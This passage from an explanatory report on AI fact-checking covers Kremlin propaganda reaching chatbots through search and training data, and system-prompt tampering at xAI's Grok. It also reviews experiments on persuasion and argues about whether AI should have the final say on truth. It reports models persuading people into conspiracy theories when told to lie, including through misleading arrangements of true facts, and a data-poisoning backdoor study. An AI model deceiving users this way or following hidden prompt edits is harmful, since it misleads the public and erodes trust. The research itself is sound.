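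Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, the links would appear with all kinds of questions. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a flood of articles has the best chance of reaching a chatbot on subjects where there is little else to find. For this reason, the two sets of findings are compatible, according to Riddle, a site about Russian affairs. Alyukov and colleagues have a better argument about intent. The network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected topics.

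An experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than another count of links. Researchers would ask the same questions with and without the network's pages in the search results. If the network causes the false answers, removing its pages should make them rarer. If it doesn't, the chatbot must be getting the claim from somewhere else. Researchers could also publish a reliable article on a neglected topic and see whether the answers improve, as in Full Fact's trial.

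*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), includes a small version of the first experiment. GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude Sonnet 5's searches, which reduced the number of answers for which these sites turned up from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly changed (10 of 34 against 13), possibly because other sites carried the same claims. NewsGuard had predicted this problem because the Pravda network copies its material from elsewhere. The sample is too small to rule out an effect from the block.

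GDI's main test, from October 2026, was limited to data voids, where Kremlin-aligned sites promote contested or false claims that mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about such claims. Each repeated the claim in about 70% of its answers, including answers that named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

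One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers, ranging from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

Other follow-ups from 2026 show that the rate depends heavily on what the researchers ask. Euronews (2026) reported on a study by the British think tank Demos, which tested five models on 50 claims from a Russian front organisation under EU and US sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, 16.6% of the answers used the organisation's material in a way that could spread its propaganda, and 52% rejected or refuted the claim. Most of the rest discussed the subject without mentioning that the information came from a sanctioned source. OpenAI replied that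 Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of ChatGPT.

The German broadcaster NDR found links to the Pravda network in answers to only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Such links can still appear in answers to neutral questions about major news. In 2026 NewsGuard found that Claude had repeated a false claim about Chinese oil deals in the Gulf and cited the Iranian state-controlled Tehran Times and a Pravda site.

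None of these studies used a random sample of users' real questions, so they can't show how often an ordinary user sees such an answer. AI companies have the data to work this out, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish it in aggregated form.

### Propaganda in the training data

A company can block a site from its chatbot's searches within minutes, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from that site. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those articles are still a tiny share of the archive, which adds roughly two billion pages a month.

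DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned from these articles, because the training data for the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of them. Instead, DFRLab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by Russia's RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

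However, DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Being in the archive is clearly not enough for a model to reproduce a site's text, perhaps because Meta, which makes Llama, filters the data before training. Even a model that can recite an article might well call the story false if asked about it.

DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 documents were enough to train a model to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. It's much less clear that 250 articles could change a model's verdict on a war that millions of other pages describe.

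Research on Chinese state media gives better evidence that propaganda can change a model's answers. According to a brief summary in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, researchers found this material in multilingual training collections, and further training on it made models' answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Developers can filter out such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's sites and others under EU sanctions from its training data.

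AI models vary a lot in how well they resist propaganda. In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language published a test of how 60 models, without web search, handled Russian propaganda in English, Estonian and Russian. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models scored highest and that Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which may have helped the other Claude models, although disinformation experts had checked its grading.

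### Could a user notice?

A user can notice a planted source if the answer links to it and they recognise the site, but the chatbot may not warn them about it. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers with a Pravda link that didn't support a false claim. Only one of these said outright that the site was a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources, and users can't see what a model learned in training.

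Influence can also come through a source the user trusts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, both of which chatbots use as evidence.

Businesses as well as governments are trying to influence AI systems. According to *AI Manipulation* by Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, more than 50 companies now sell "generative engine optimisation", which means adapting a client's web pages so that AI systems are more likely to use them. Miller expects propagandists to adopt the same techniques. Ordinary advertisers may have as much reason to use them, and a product claim that a chatbot finds on the web carries no "sponsored" label in its answer.

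### The company that runs the model

A company can change its chatbot's verdicts by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each user's message. The change takes effect immediately for every user. The best-documented examples involve Grok, and all are from 2025.

In February, users who asked Grok about its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions this as a precedent for the May incident.

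On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

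The May change was easy to notice because Grok gave the answer to people who hadn't asked about South Africa. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, most users would never have seen the answer, and those who did might have taken it for Grok's ordinary verdict.

In early July, xAI added instructions to Grok's prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. Journalists could read the new instructions because xAI published the prompt on GitHub, and the company soon deleted the one about politically incorrect claims.

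When xAI apologised on 12 July, though, it blamed an update to other code. It said the update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, and that these had made Grok copy the tone and views of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. If this is right, the published prompt was not the full set of instructions Grok was following, and outsiders who read it would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

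That month, users also discovered that the newly released Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions when asked about subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, though no instruction told it to. They found out only because Grok displayed its searches in its reasoning. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and looked for what its maker might think. The company then changed the prompt to prevent this.

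### What other developers disclose

When xAI published Grok's prompts, it and Anthropic were among the few large developers to have done so, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The others mostly publish principles:

| Developer | What it has published about contested questions |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok's prompts, which in May 2025 told it to be extremely sceptical |
| Anthropic | Prompts for its Claude apps, and a "constitution" that asks for balance on contested questions and plain statements where the evidence is clear |
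| OpenAI | The Model Spec, which asks for an objective point of view and gives more attention to better-supported positions |
| Google | Guidelines for the Gemini app, which ask for several points of view where there is no consensus |
| Meta | A statement in April 2025 that its Llama models should be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue |

A published prompt shows what a company told the model on a given day, while a document such as the Model Spec describes what the company is trying to achieve in training. Neither lets a user predict the verdict on a particular claim. All these developers leave room for judgment about which questions the evidence has settled, and that judgment often decides the verdict. For example, a chatbot asked about a claim that a vaccine is unsafe will call it false if it treats the vaccine's safety as settled, but will describe two sides if it treats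 the question as open.

The documents also say little about which sites a chatbot's search favours or blocks. In reply to the Demos study, OpenAI said it has teams working to limit low-credibility sources. This is a reasonable response to the Pravda network, but it is technically similar to the February instruction for Grok to ignore Musk's critics, because both remove sources before the user sees an answer. Without a list of blocked sites, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is blocking propaganda or criticism of itself.

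A user who sees one answer can't detect a change like this. Outsiders have a better chance if they ask a chatbot the same questions every day, as Full Fact did for its benchmark, and look for sudden shifts in the answers. They would still have to work out whether the company changed the prompt, the search or the model.

### Government rules in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, not those that companies offer to the public. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said the order's main target was diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

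The order requires a model to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means that developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

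Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order in a memo of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Every new contract for a language model must include the two requirements, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow its guidance for those systems too.

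The memo contains no test of whether an answer is true or neutral. Instead, it tells agencies to collect documents. Every seller must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for more, including:

- the system prompts that tell the model how to respond when evidence is incomplete or contradictory
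- the types of answers that its filters block
- the results of tests for political bias
- any changes made to comply with another government's rules.

If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets sellers evaluate their own models and does little to scrutinise existing contracts.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the memo as in force. It will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026), dated 8 May, gives the department's purchasing staff guidance on the memo.

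People disagree about how this will affect verdicts. The order's supporters can point out that it asks for accuracy and disclosure. Axios notes that the memo reads more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than like the order's title. But "truthful" and "neutral" have no agreed meaning on the questions that politicians dispute. An official who dislikes an accurate answer could call it ideological, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid such answers. Companies often sell the same model to agencies and the public, so a change made for the government could reach everyone. No published case shows that this has happened, but a user would probably not notice if it did.

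### Government rules in China

China regulates what public chatbots may say. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines state power or national unity, along with false and harmful information. They also require providers to make answers more accurate and reliable, which can conflict with the political requirements when the official account of an event is wrong. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

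A technical document from February 2024 describes how providers should test for this. They need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a provider can't comply by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated text, pictures and video since September 2025, but the labels don't show whether the content is true.

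Users can easily notice a refusal. DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, and one study found that Chinese chatbots avoided about 36% of political questions while ChatGPT avoided none, according to the newsletter International Intrigue. Users have a much harder time noticing when an answer leaves out a fact or repeats the official position in a neutral tone.

The same is true in other countries where the state controls the media. Centrum.cz reports a test in which Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. That figure doesn't show whether the cause was the law, the company's instructions or the Russian text in Alice's training data. A user who suspects such influence can put the same question to a chatbot from another country, or ask it in another language. If the answers differ, something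 other than the facts is affecting at least one of them, but the difference doesn't show which one is right.

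## Do AI verdicts help people tell true from false?

An AI's verdicts matter only if people change their beliefs after reading them. Even accurate verdicts may not help, because readers can ignore them or start to doubt true claims as well as false ones.

### How researchers measure the benefit

The usual measure is discernment, which is the share of true items that people believe minus the share of false items that they believe. A made-up experiment with news headlines shows why both shares matter:

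| What people saw | Believed true headlines | Believed false headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines only | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| A general warning about fake news | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| An accurate verdict on each headline | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

The general warning reduces belief in false headlines by 10 points, or a third, but it reduces belief in true headlines by the same 10 points, so people are no better at telling the two apart. Testing only false headlines would make the warning look like a success.

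Wack and Warren cite 2024 experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but also made factual information seem less credible. Labels can also cause the opposite problem. In a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

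Many people are already too sceptical of news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles and found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. This scepticism bias was about twice as large in studies that showed headlines with pictures as in studies that showed headlines alone (0.45 against 0.23 on a standardised scale). People in both kinds of study were about equally good at telling true news from false, which suggests that people can become more suspicious without becoming more discerning.

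### The first large experiment with AI fact-checks

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested whether ChatGPT's fact-checks help people tell true headlines from false ones in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. DeVerna also led the PolitiFact test described earlier. PNAS published the experiment in 2024, but the researchers collected the ChatGPT data in March 2023, using version 3.5.

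They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-check of each one, and some could click a button to see it. ChatGPT's verdicts were much better on the false headlines than on the true ones:

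| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The fact-checks did not improve discernment. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among participants who always saw them than among those who saw only headlines, a difference that could be due to chance. It was almost unchanged among those who could choose whether to see the fact-checks.

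ChatGPT's answers had two harmful effects that are not visible in the average. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them, perhaps because readers took "it is possible" as mild support. Together, these effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. However, the first result comes from only four headlines and the second from only two, and the analysis was not planned in advance.

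Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because belief in true headlines rose by 16 points. The researchers didn't tell participants who had written these fact-checks, so the result doesn't show that readers trust people more than AI. Each fact-check began by stating clearly and correctly whether the claim was true or false, while ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. The researchers also tested the human-written fact-checks a year after ChatGPT's, with new participants.

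Short labels can work when they are always right. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study by Martel and Rand of more than 14,000 Americans, in which warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%. The labels also reduced sharing of those headlines by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

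When participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who opened the fact-check of a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called it false. The fact-check probably didn't cause this. People may have opened it mainly for headlines they already believed, and then ignored the verdict.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

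Costello, Pennycook and Rand got a very different result in 2024, when they had people discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI. Belief in the theory fell substantially, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.2, and tested what caused the effect.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI condensed this into a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI that had instructions to argue against it, and rated the statement again. The average starting rating was about 81. The researchers used GPT-4 for 1,290 participants and GPT-5.2 for another 903, changing one feature of the conversation at a time:

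| Version | Model | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | GPT-4 | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the participant's belief | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
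| Conversation about an unrelated topic | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The GPT-4 comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so the other changes may have had effects too small to detect. Deference to AI isn't the main explanation. Belief fell by about 11 points even among people with low trust in AI, and a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues got similar results when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

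Despite the 15-point fall, most participants who had thought their theory was more likely true than false still thought so after talking to GPT-5.2, while 23% now thought it more likely false.

The method also works on theories only a few days old, though less strongly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and within 8 days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI about these theories lowered belief by about 7 points more than conversations about something else, compared with only about 1 point for a list of the known facts.

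When little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on evidence and more often advised people to wait for it. This reduced belief in the conspiracy theories without increasing trust in the official explanation. Advice to wait may be the most useful answer a chatbot can give before anyone has published evidence about an event.

### Why the two results can both be right

The most important difference is that the researchers told the AI in the conspiracy experiments which side to argue, and nearly all popular conspiracy theories are false, so it didn't have to work out what was true. ChatGPT had to judge each headline itself, and half were true.

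The two kinds of experiment also measured different things. *Just the Facts* measured participants' belief in theories they had named, but not their belief in true statements. An AI that made people doubt everything would also have lowered their belief in those theories. The results therefore show that an AI can reduce false beliefs, but not that it helps people tell true from false.

The models differed as well. GPT-3.5 had no web search in this experiment and gave uncertain verdicts on most of the true headlines. In the survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, fact-checks from newer chatbots changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks usually do, which suggests that better models account for part of the difference.

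Finally, a short verdict gives readers less reason to change their minds than an argument that addresses their own evidence. The argument seems to matter more than the conversation, because a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The list of facts about the two attacks, which was not tailored, had little effect. None of these experiments compared a short verdict with a tailored argument using the same claims and model, so it is unclear how much each of these differences matters.

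### Persuasion without accuracy

If facts are what persuade people, false "facts" may work just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI then argued for it or against it, with permission to lie in all but one of the experiments:

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
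|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and its standard safeguards made no clear difference. GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. Developers can evidently build models that resist such instructions, but the other three companies had not done so.

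Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting the theories by about two-thirds. Some of the remaining effect came from true statements that the model selected and arranged to mislead. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Checking each sentence of an AI's answer for accuracy would not catch this kind of deception.

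When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level. Debunking had a much larger effect than promotion on what people said they would post online. The share of participants who said they would post in support of the theory fell by 24 points after they talked to an AI that argued against it.

Unlike ordinary fact-checking chatbots, these models were instructed to mislead. But research on political persuasion suggests that people have trouble noticing inaccurate claims even when models have no such instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. The training and prompting methods that made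 models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, which reduced its checkable claims per conversation from 37 to about 12.

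The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their conversation partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically 10 months later, the AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

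These two studies measured opinions on policy, which are not simply true or false, so they didn't test discernment. But they suggest that readers can't be relied on to filter out an AI's mistakes. If so, whether an AI's verdicts help depends largely on how often they are right.

A simplified calculation shows how much. Suppose that each verdict moves a reader's belief by *m* points in the direction of the verdict. The AI correctly labels a share *a* of true claims and a share *b* of false claims, and gives the rest the opposite label. On average, belief in true claims rises by *m*(2*a* − 1) and belief in false claims falls by *m*(2*b* − 1). Adding the two gives

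change in discernment = 2*m*(*a* + *b* − 1)

| AI (with *m* = 12) | True claims labelled correctly | False claims labelled correctly | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on both | 90% | 90% | +19 points |
| Too suspicious | 40% | 90% | +7 |
| Calls everything false | 0% | 100% | 0 |

An AI that calls everything false has the same effect as the general warning about fake news: it lowers belief in true and false claims alike. In practice, some verdicts change beliefs more than others. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT's correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief, so the formula would have predicted a gain that didn't occur.

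### Whose verdicts people trust

Americans generally prefer expert fact-checkers to ordinary people. But Glauser describes a 2025 study by Martel and colleagues in which both Democrats and Republicans could trust a "jury" of ordinary people at least as much as experts. The jury had to be large, include equal numbers from each political side, and discuss the case before deciding.

Glauser notes that much less is known about how the public sees AI fact-checks. In September 2026 Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok rates the claims it checks as true. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, and the actual figure in their data was 51%. People seem to have a realistic idea of how often Grok does this, but the question doesn't measure whether they trust its verdicts.

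Trusting AI more doesn't necessarily help people tell true from false. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade both into false beliefs and out of them, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. In the first experiment, trust in AI also rose slightly more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory than after one that debunked it, so people may come to trust an AI more when it tells them what they half believe than when it corrects them.

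### Relying on the AI too much

Over-reliance means following an AI's verdict when one's own judgment would have been better. For example, belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, so more participants would have judged those headlines correctly without the fact-check.

The experiments described here can't show whether people check less for themselves once they have an AI to ask, or become worse at checking over time. None of them followed people who used an AI fact-checker regularly, and the follow-ups months later measured what people believed, not how they checked claims. A better test would have one group use an AI fact-checker for several weeks while another group went without one. Both groups would then judge new claims, true and false, without help.

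The closest evidence comes from the follow-ups to the two experiments on assassinations, and it is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on his property. Participants who had talked to the AI about the first attempt were less likely than the others to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people, with odds about half as high.

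After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants about a shooting at a church in Michigan. Those who had talked to the AI were as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about the shooting, although they scored about 3 points lower on belief in conspiracy theories in general. Some may have learned to ask for evidence, or they may just have become less receptive to any claim of a cover-up, including a true one.

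## Should an AI have the final say on what is true?

An AI that checks facts can have one of three roles. An adviser gives its verdict to a person, who decides what to believe or do. A first decision-maker gives verdicts that take effect at once but can be overturned on appeal. A final arbiter gives verdicts that nobody can appeal.

Suppose an AI wrongly calls a post false. If it only advises readers, it may mislead them, but they can still look further. If it makes the first decision for a social network, the network removes the post until the author wins an appeal. If it has the final say, the post stays down because nobody can overrule the AI.

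Chatbots are officially advisers, but in practice a chatbot has the final say for a reader who never checks its answers. An AI's decision is also effectively final for people who don't know they can appeal it or can't afford to.

### The case for letting the AI decide

If an AI makes fewer errors than any person or committee, always following it should produce the fewest errors, and letting people overrule it could add more. An AI is also fast and cheap. Grok typically answers on X in about a minute, while a Community Note takes hours to appear.

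An AI can also apply the same standard to every claim, but how consistently it does so depends on the model. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models to settle each of 259 disputed bets on real events three times. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times for 96% of the bets, but GPT-4o did so for only 64%.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has made the best-known argument for this kind of deference, though she had human authorities in mind. She argues that if someone is reliably better than you at finding the truth about a subject, you should let their judgment replace your own reasons rather than weigh the two together. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the same argument as applied to AI.

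Suppose an AI and a person each judge the same 1,000 claims as true or false. The AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 230 claims, and the AI would be right on about 190 of them, which is why giving it the final say is attractive.

| What the person does | Errors in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 200 |
| Overrules the AI in half of the disagreements, chosen at random | 125 |
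| Always follows the AI | 50 |
| Overrules the AI on 30 claims and is right about 24 of them | 32 |

Overruling the AI helps only if the person is right more than half of the times they do it. Someone who can't tell when they are more likely to be right than the AI should always follow it. The last row is different because the person has picked out claims on which they have information the AI lacks, such as what Full Fact's reporters learned by ringing a council about a poster.

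Lange therefore rejects complete deference. His rule is to follow a reliable AI unless one of these conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the subjects on which people have tested the AI
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors
- a person or another AI of similar reliability disagrees
- the user has evidence that the AI may well not have considered.

The last condition is the hardest to apply honestly, because people who believe a conspiracy theory usually think they have evidence the experts have ignored.

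Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. Rico Hauswald argues that some systems can, because authority depends on being in a better position to know. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) replies that no AI can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. A lack of expertise matters less for fact-checking than it might seem. People sensibly trust a thermometer's reading over their own sense of the temperature, though the thermometer has no expertise, because they can show that it is more accurate.

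In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that help a non-expert choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinion of people who assess experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best of these. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. It is harder to show that an AI fact-checker is reliable.

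Most accuracy figures for AI on political fact-checks measure how often it agrees with PolitiFact or another human fact-checker. An AI that disagrees with PolitiFact is marked wrong even if it is right, so no result on such a test could show that it is better than PolitiFact. The case for giving an AI the final say depends on it being better than the alternatives, and these tests can't establish that.

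### Claims without a single verdict

Some claims have no true-or-false answer for an AI to find. The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler made this argument about human fact-checkers in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They objected that fact-checkers rated predictions before the predicted events could happen and treated statements containing several claims as one fact. In their view, fact-checkers assumed that facts are never open to interpretation, and therefore that a politician who interpreted them differently must be lying.

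Michelle Amazeen, a media researcher, replied in 2015 that some of their examples came from organisations that didn't check facts regularly, and that they had not measured how common the faults were. In her own comparison, fact-checkers agreed closely with one another. Uscinski answered that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because fact-checkers who shared a political bias would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and disputed claims about causes or the future.

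Both sides are right about some claims. Fact-checkers agree well on plain falsehoods, as Amazeen would expect, but much less on claims in the middle of the scale. Uscinski's reply about shared bias is harder to apply to a simple count that anyone can look up, such as the number of manufacturing jobs in a given month.

An AI has the same difficulty even with trivial questions. After the 2026 Super Bowl, people who had bet on who would perform there argued about whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" by dancing on stage. Everyone knew what she had done, but they disagreed about what the word meant. According to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), one betting site decided that she had performed, while another made no decision and in effect gave refunds.

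When the truth of a claim depends on how a term is defined, an AI adviser can explain that, and current models can do this. An AI with the final say would leave the question unsettled if it only gave that explanation. To settle it, the AI would have to choose a definition, and in politics people are often arguing about which definition to use.

### How a final arbiter would find its mistakes

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against unchallengeable authority in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). People make mistakes, he wrote, but they can correct them through experience and discussion. Our best reason for trusting a belief is that everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has succeeded. If an authority ends the discussion, we lose this reason, even if its verdict is right.

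A defender of AI can reply that Mill was writing about the suppression of opinions, and that people can go on arguing after an AI has called a claim false. This is a good reply if the AI only gives advice. It is weaker if the AI also decides which posts people see, because it may hide evidence against its own verdict.

Another reply is that engineers could find the errors by testing the AI. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper that applies Mill's ideas to AI, argues that this plan is circular. The engineers need to know that the AI is reliable before they can know that a claim it flagged is really misinformation, but they can't know that it is reliable until they know that the claims it flags are really misinformation. In addition, they can test only a very small sample of its decisions.

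They could try to avoid this circularity by testing the AI against what experts agree on. But according to the paper, the best-established scientific facts, such as that the Sun is a star, are seldom the ones that politicians dispute. An AI could get all the established facts right and still be unreliable on vaccines or taxes.

Later evidence sometimes confirms or refutes an AI's verdict, as an eclipse can confirm or refute the prediction of Goldman's astronomer. For example, a statistics office may publish a figure, or a reporter may find the original video. But somebody has to keep investigating after the AI has given its verdict, and a newsroom has less reason to pay for that if the verdict is final.

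### One arbiter for everyone

Relying on one AI to settle facts changes how errors spread, even if the AI is accurate. Suppose 1,000 people each check the same claim with a different source, and each source is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 100 people are wrong, and the other 900 can correct them. If everyone instead asks one AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the average falls to 50, but whenever the AI is wrong, all 1,000 people are wrong and none of them can correct the others.

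If these people then vote on what to do, the majority is almost never wrong when they use separate sources, but it is wrong 5% of the time when they all use the single AI, even though individuals who use the AI make only half as many errors.

An obvious reply is to use several AIs. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggested that if different developers built the systems independently, many of their biases would cancel out, though shared errors would remain. Models do share many errors, and a recent test shows that this matters.

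In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B the same search results and asked them 1,189 yes-or-no questions about real events. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time and the best voting method 83.4%, a gain of about 12 questions. Three models with independent errors would have reached 85% by majority vote even if each had been right only 76% of the time.

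When the three models debated, each could read the others' reasoning and change its answer. Accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than that of any of the models alone. Kota found that models that were confident but wrong had led others to abandon correct answers. The models were small or older, and stronger ones may be harder to mislead.

### Control and accountability

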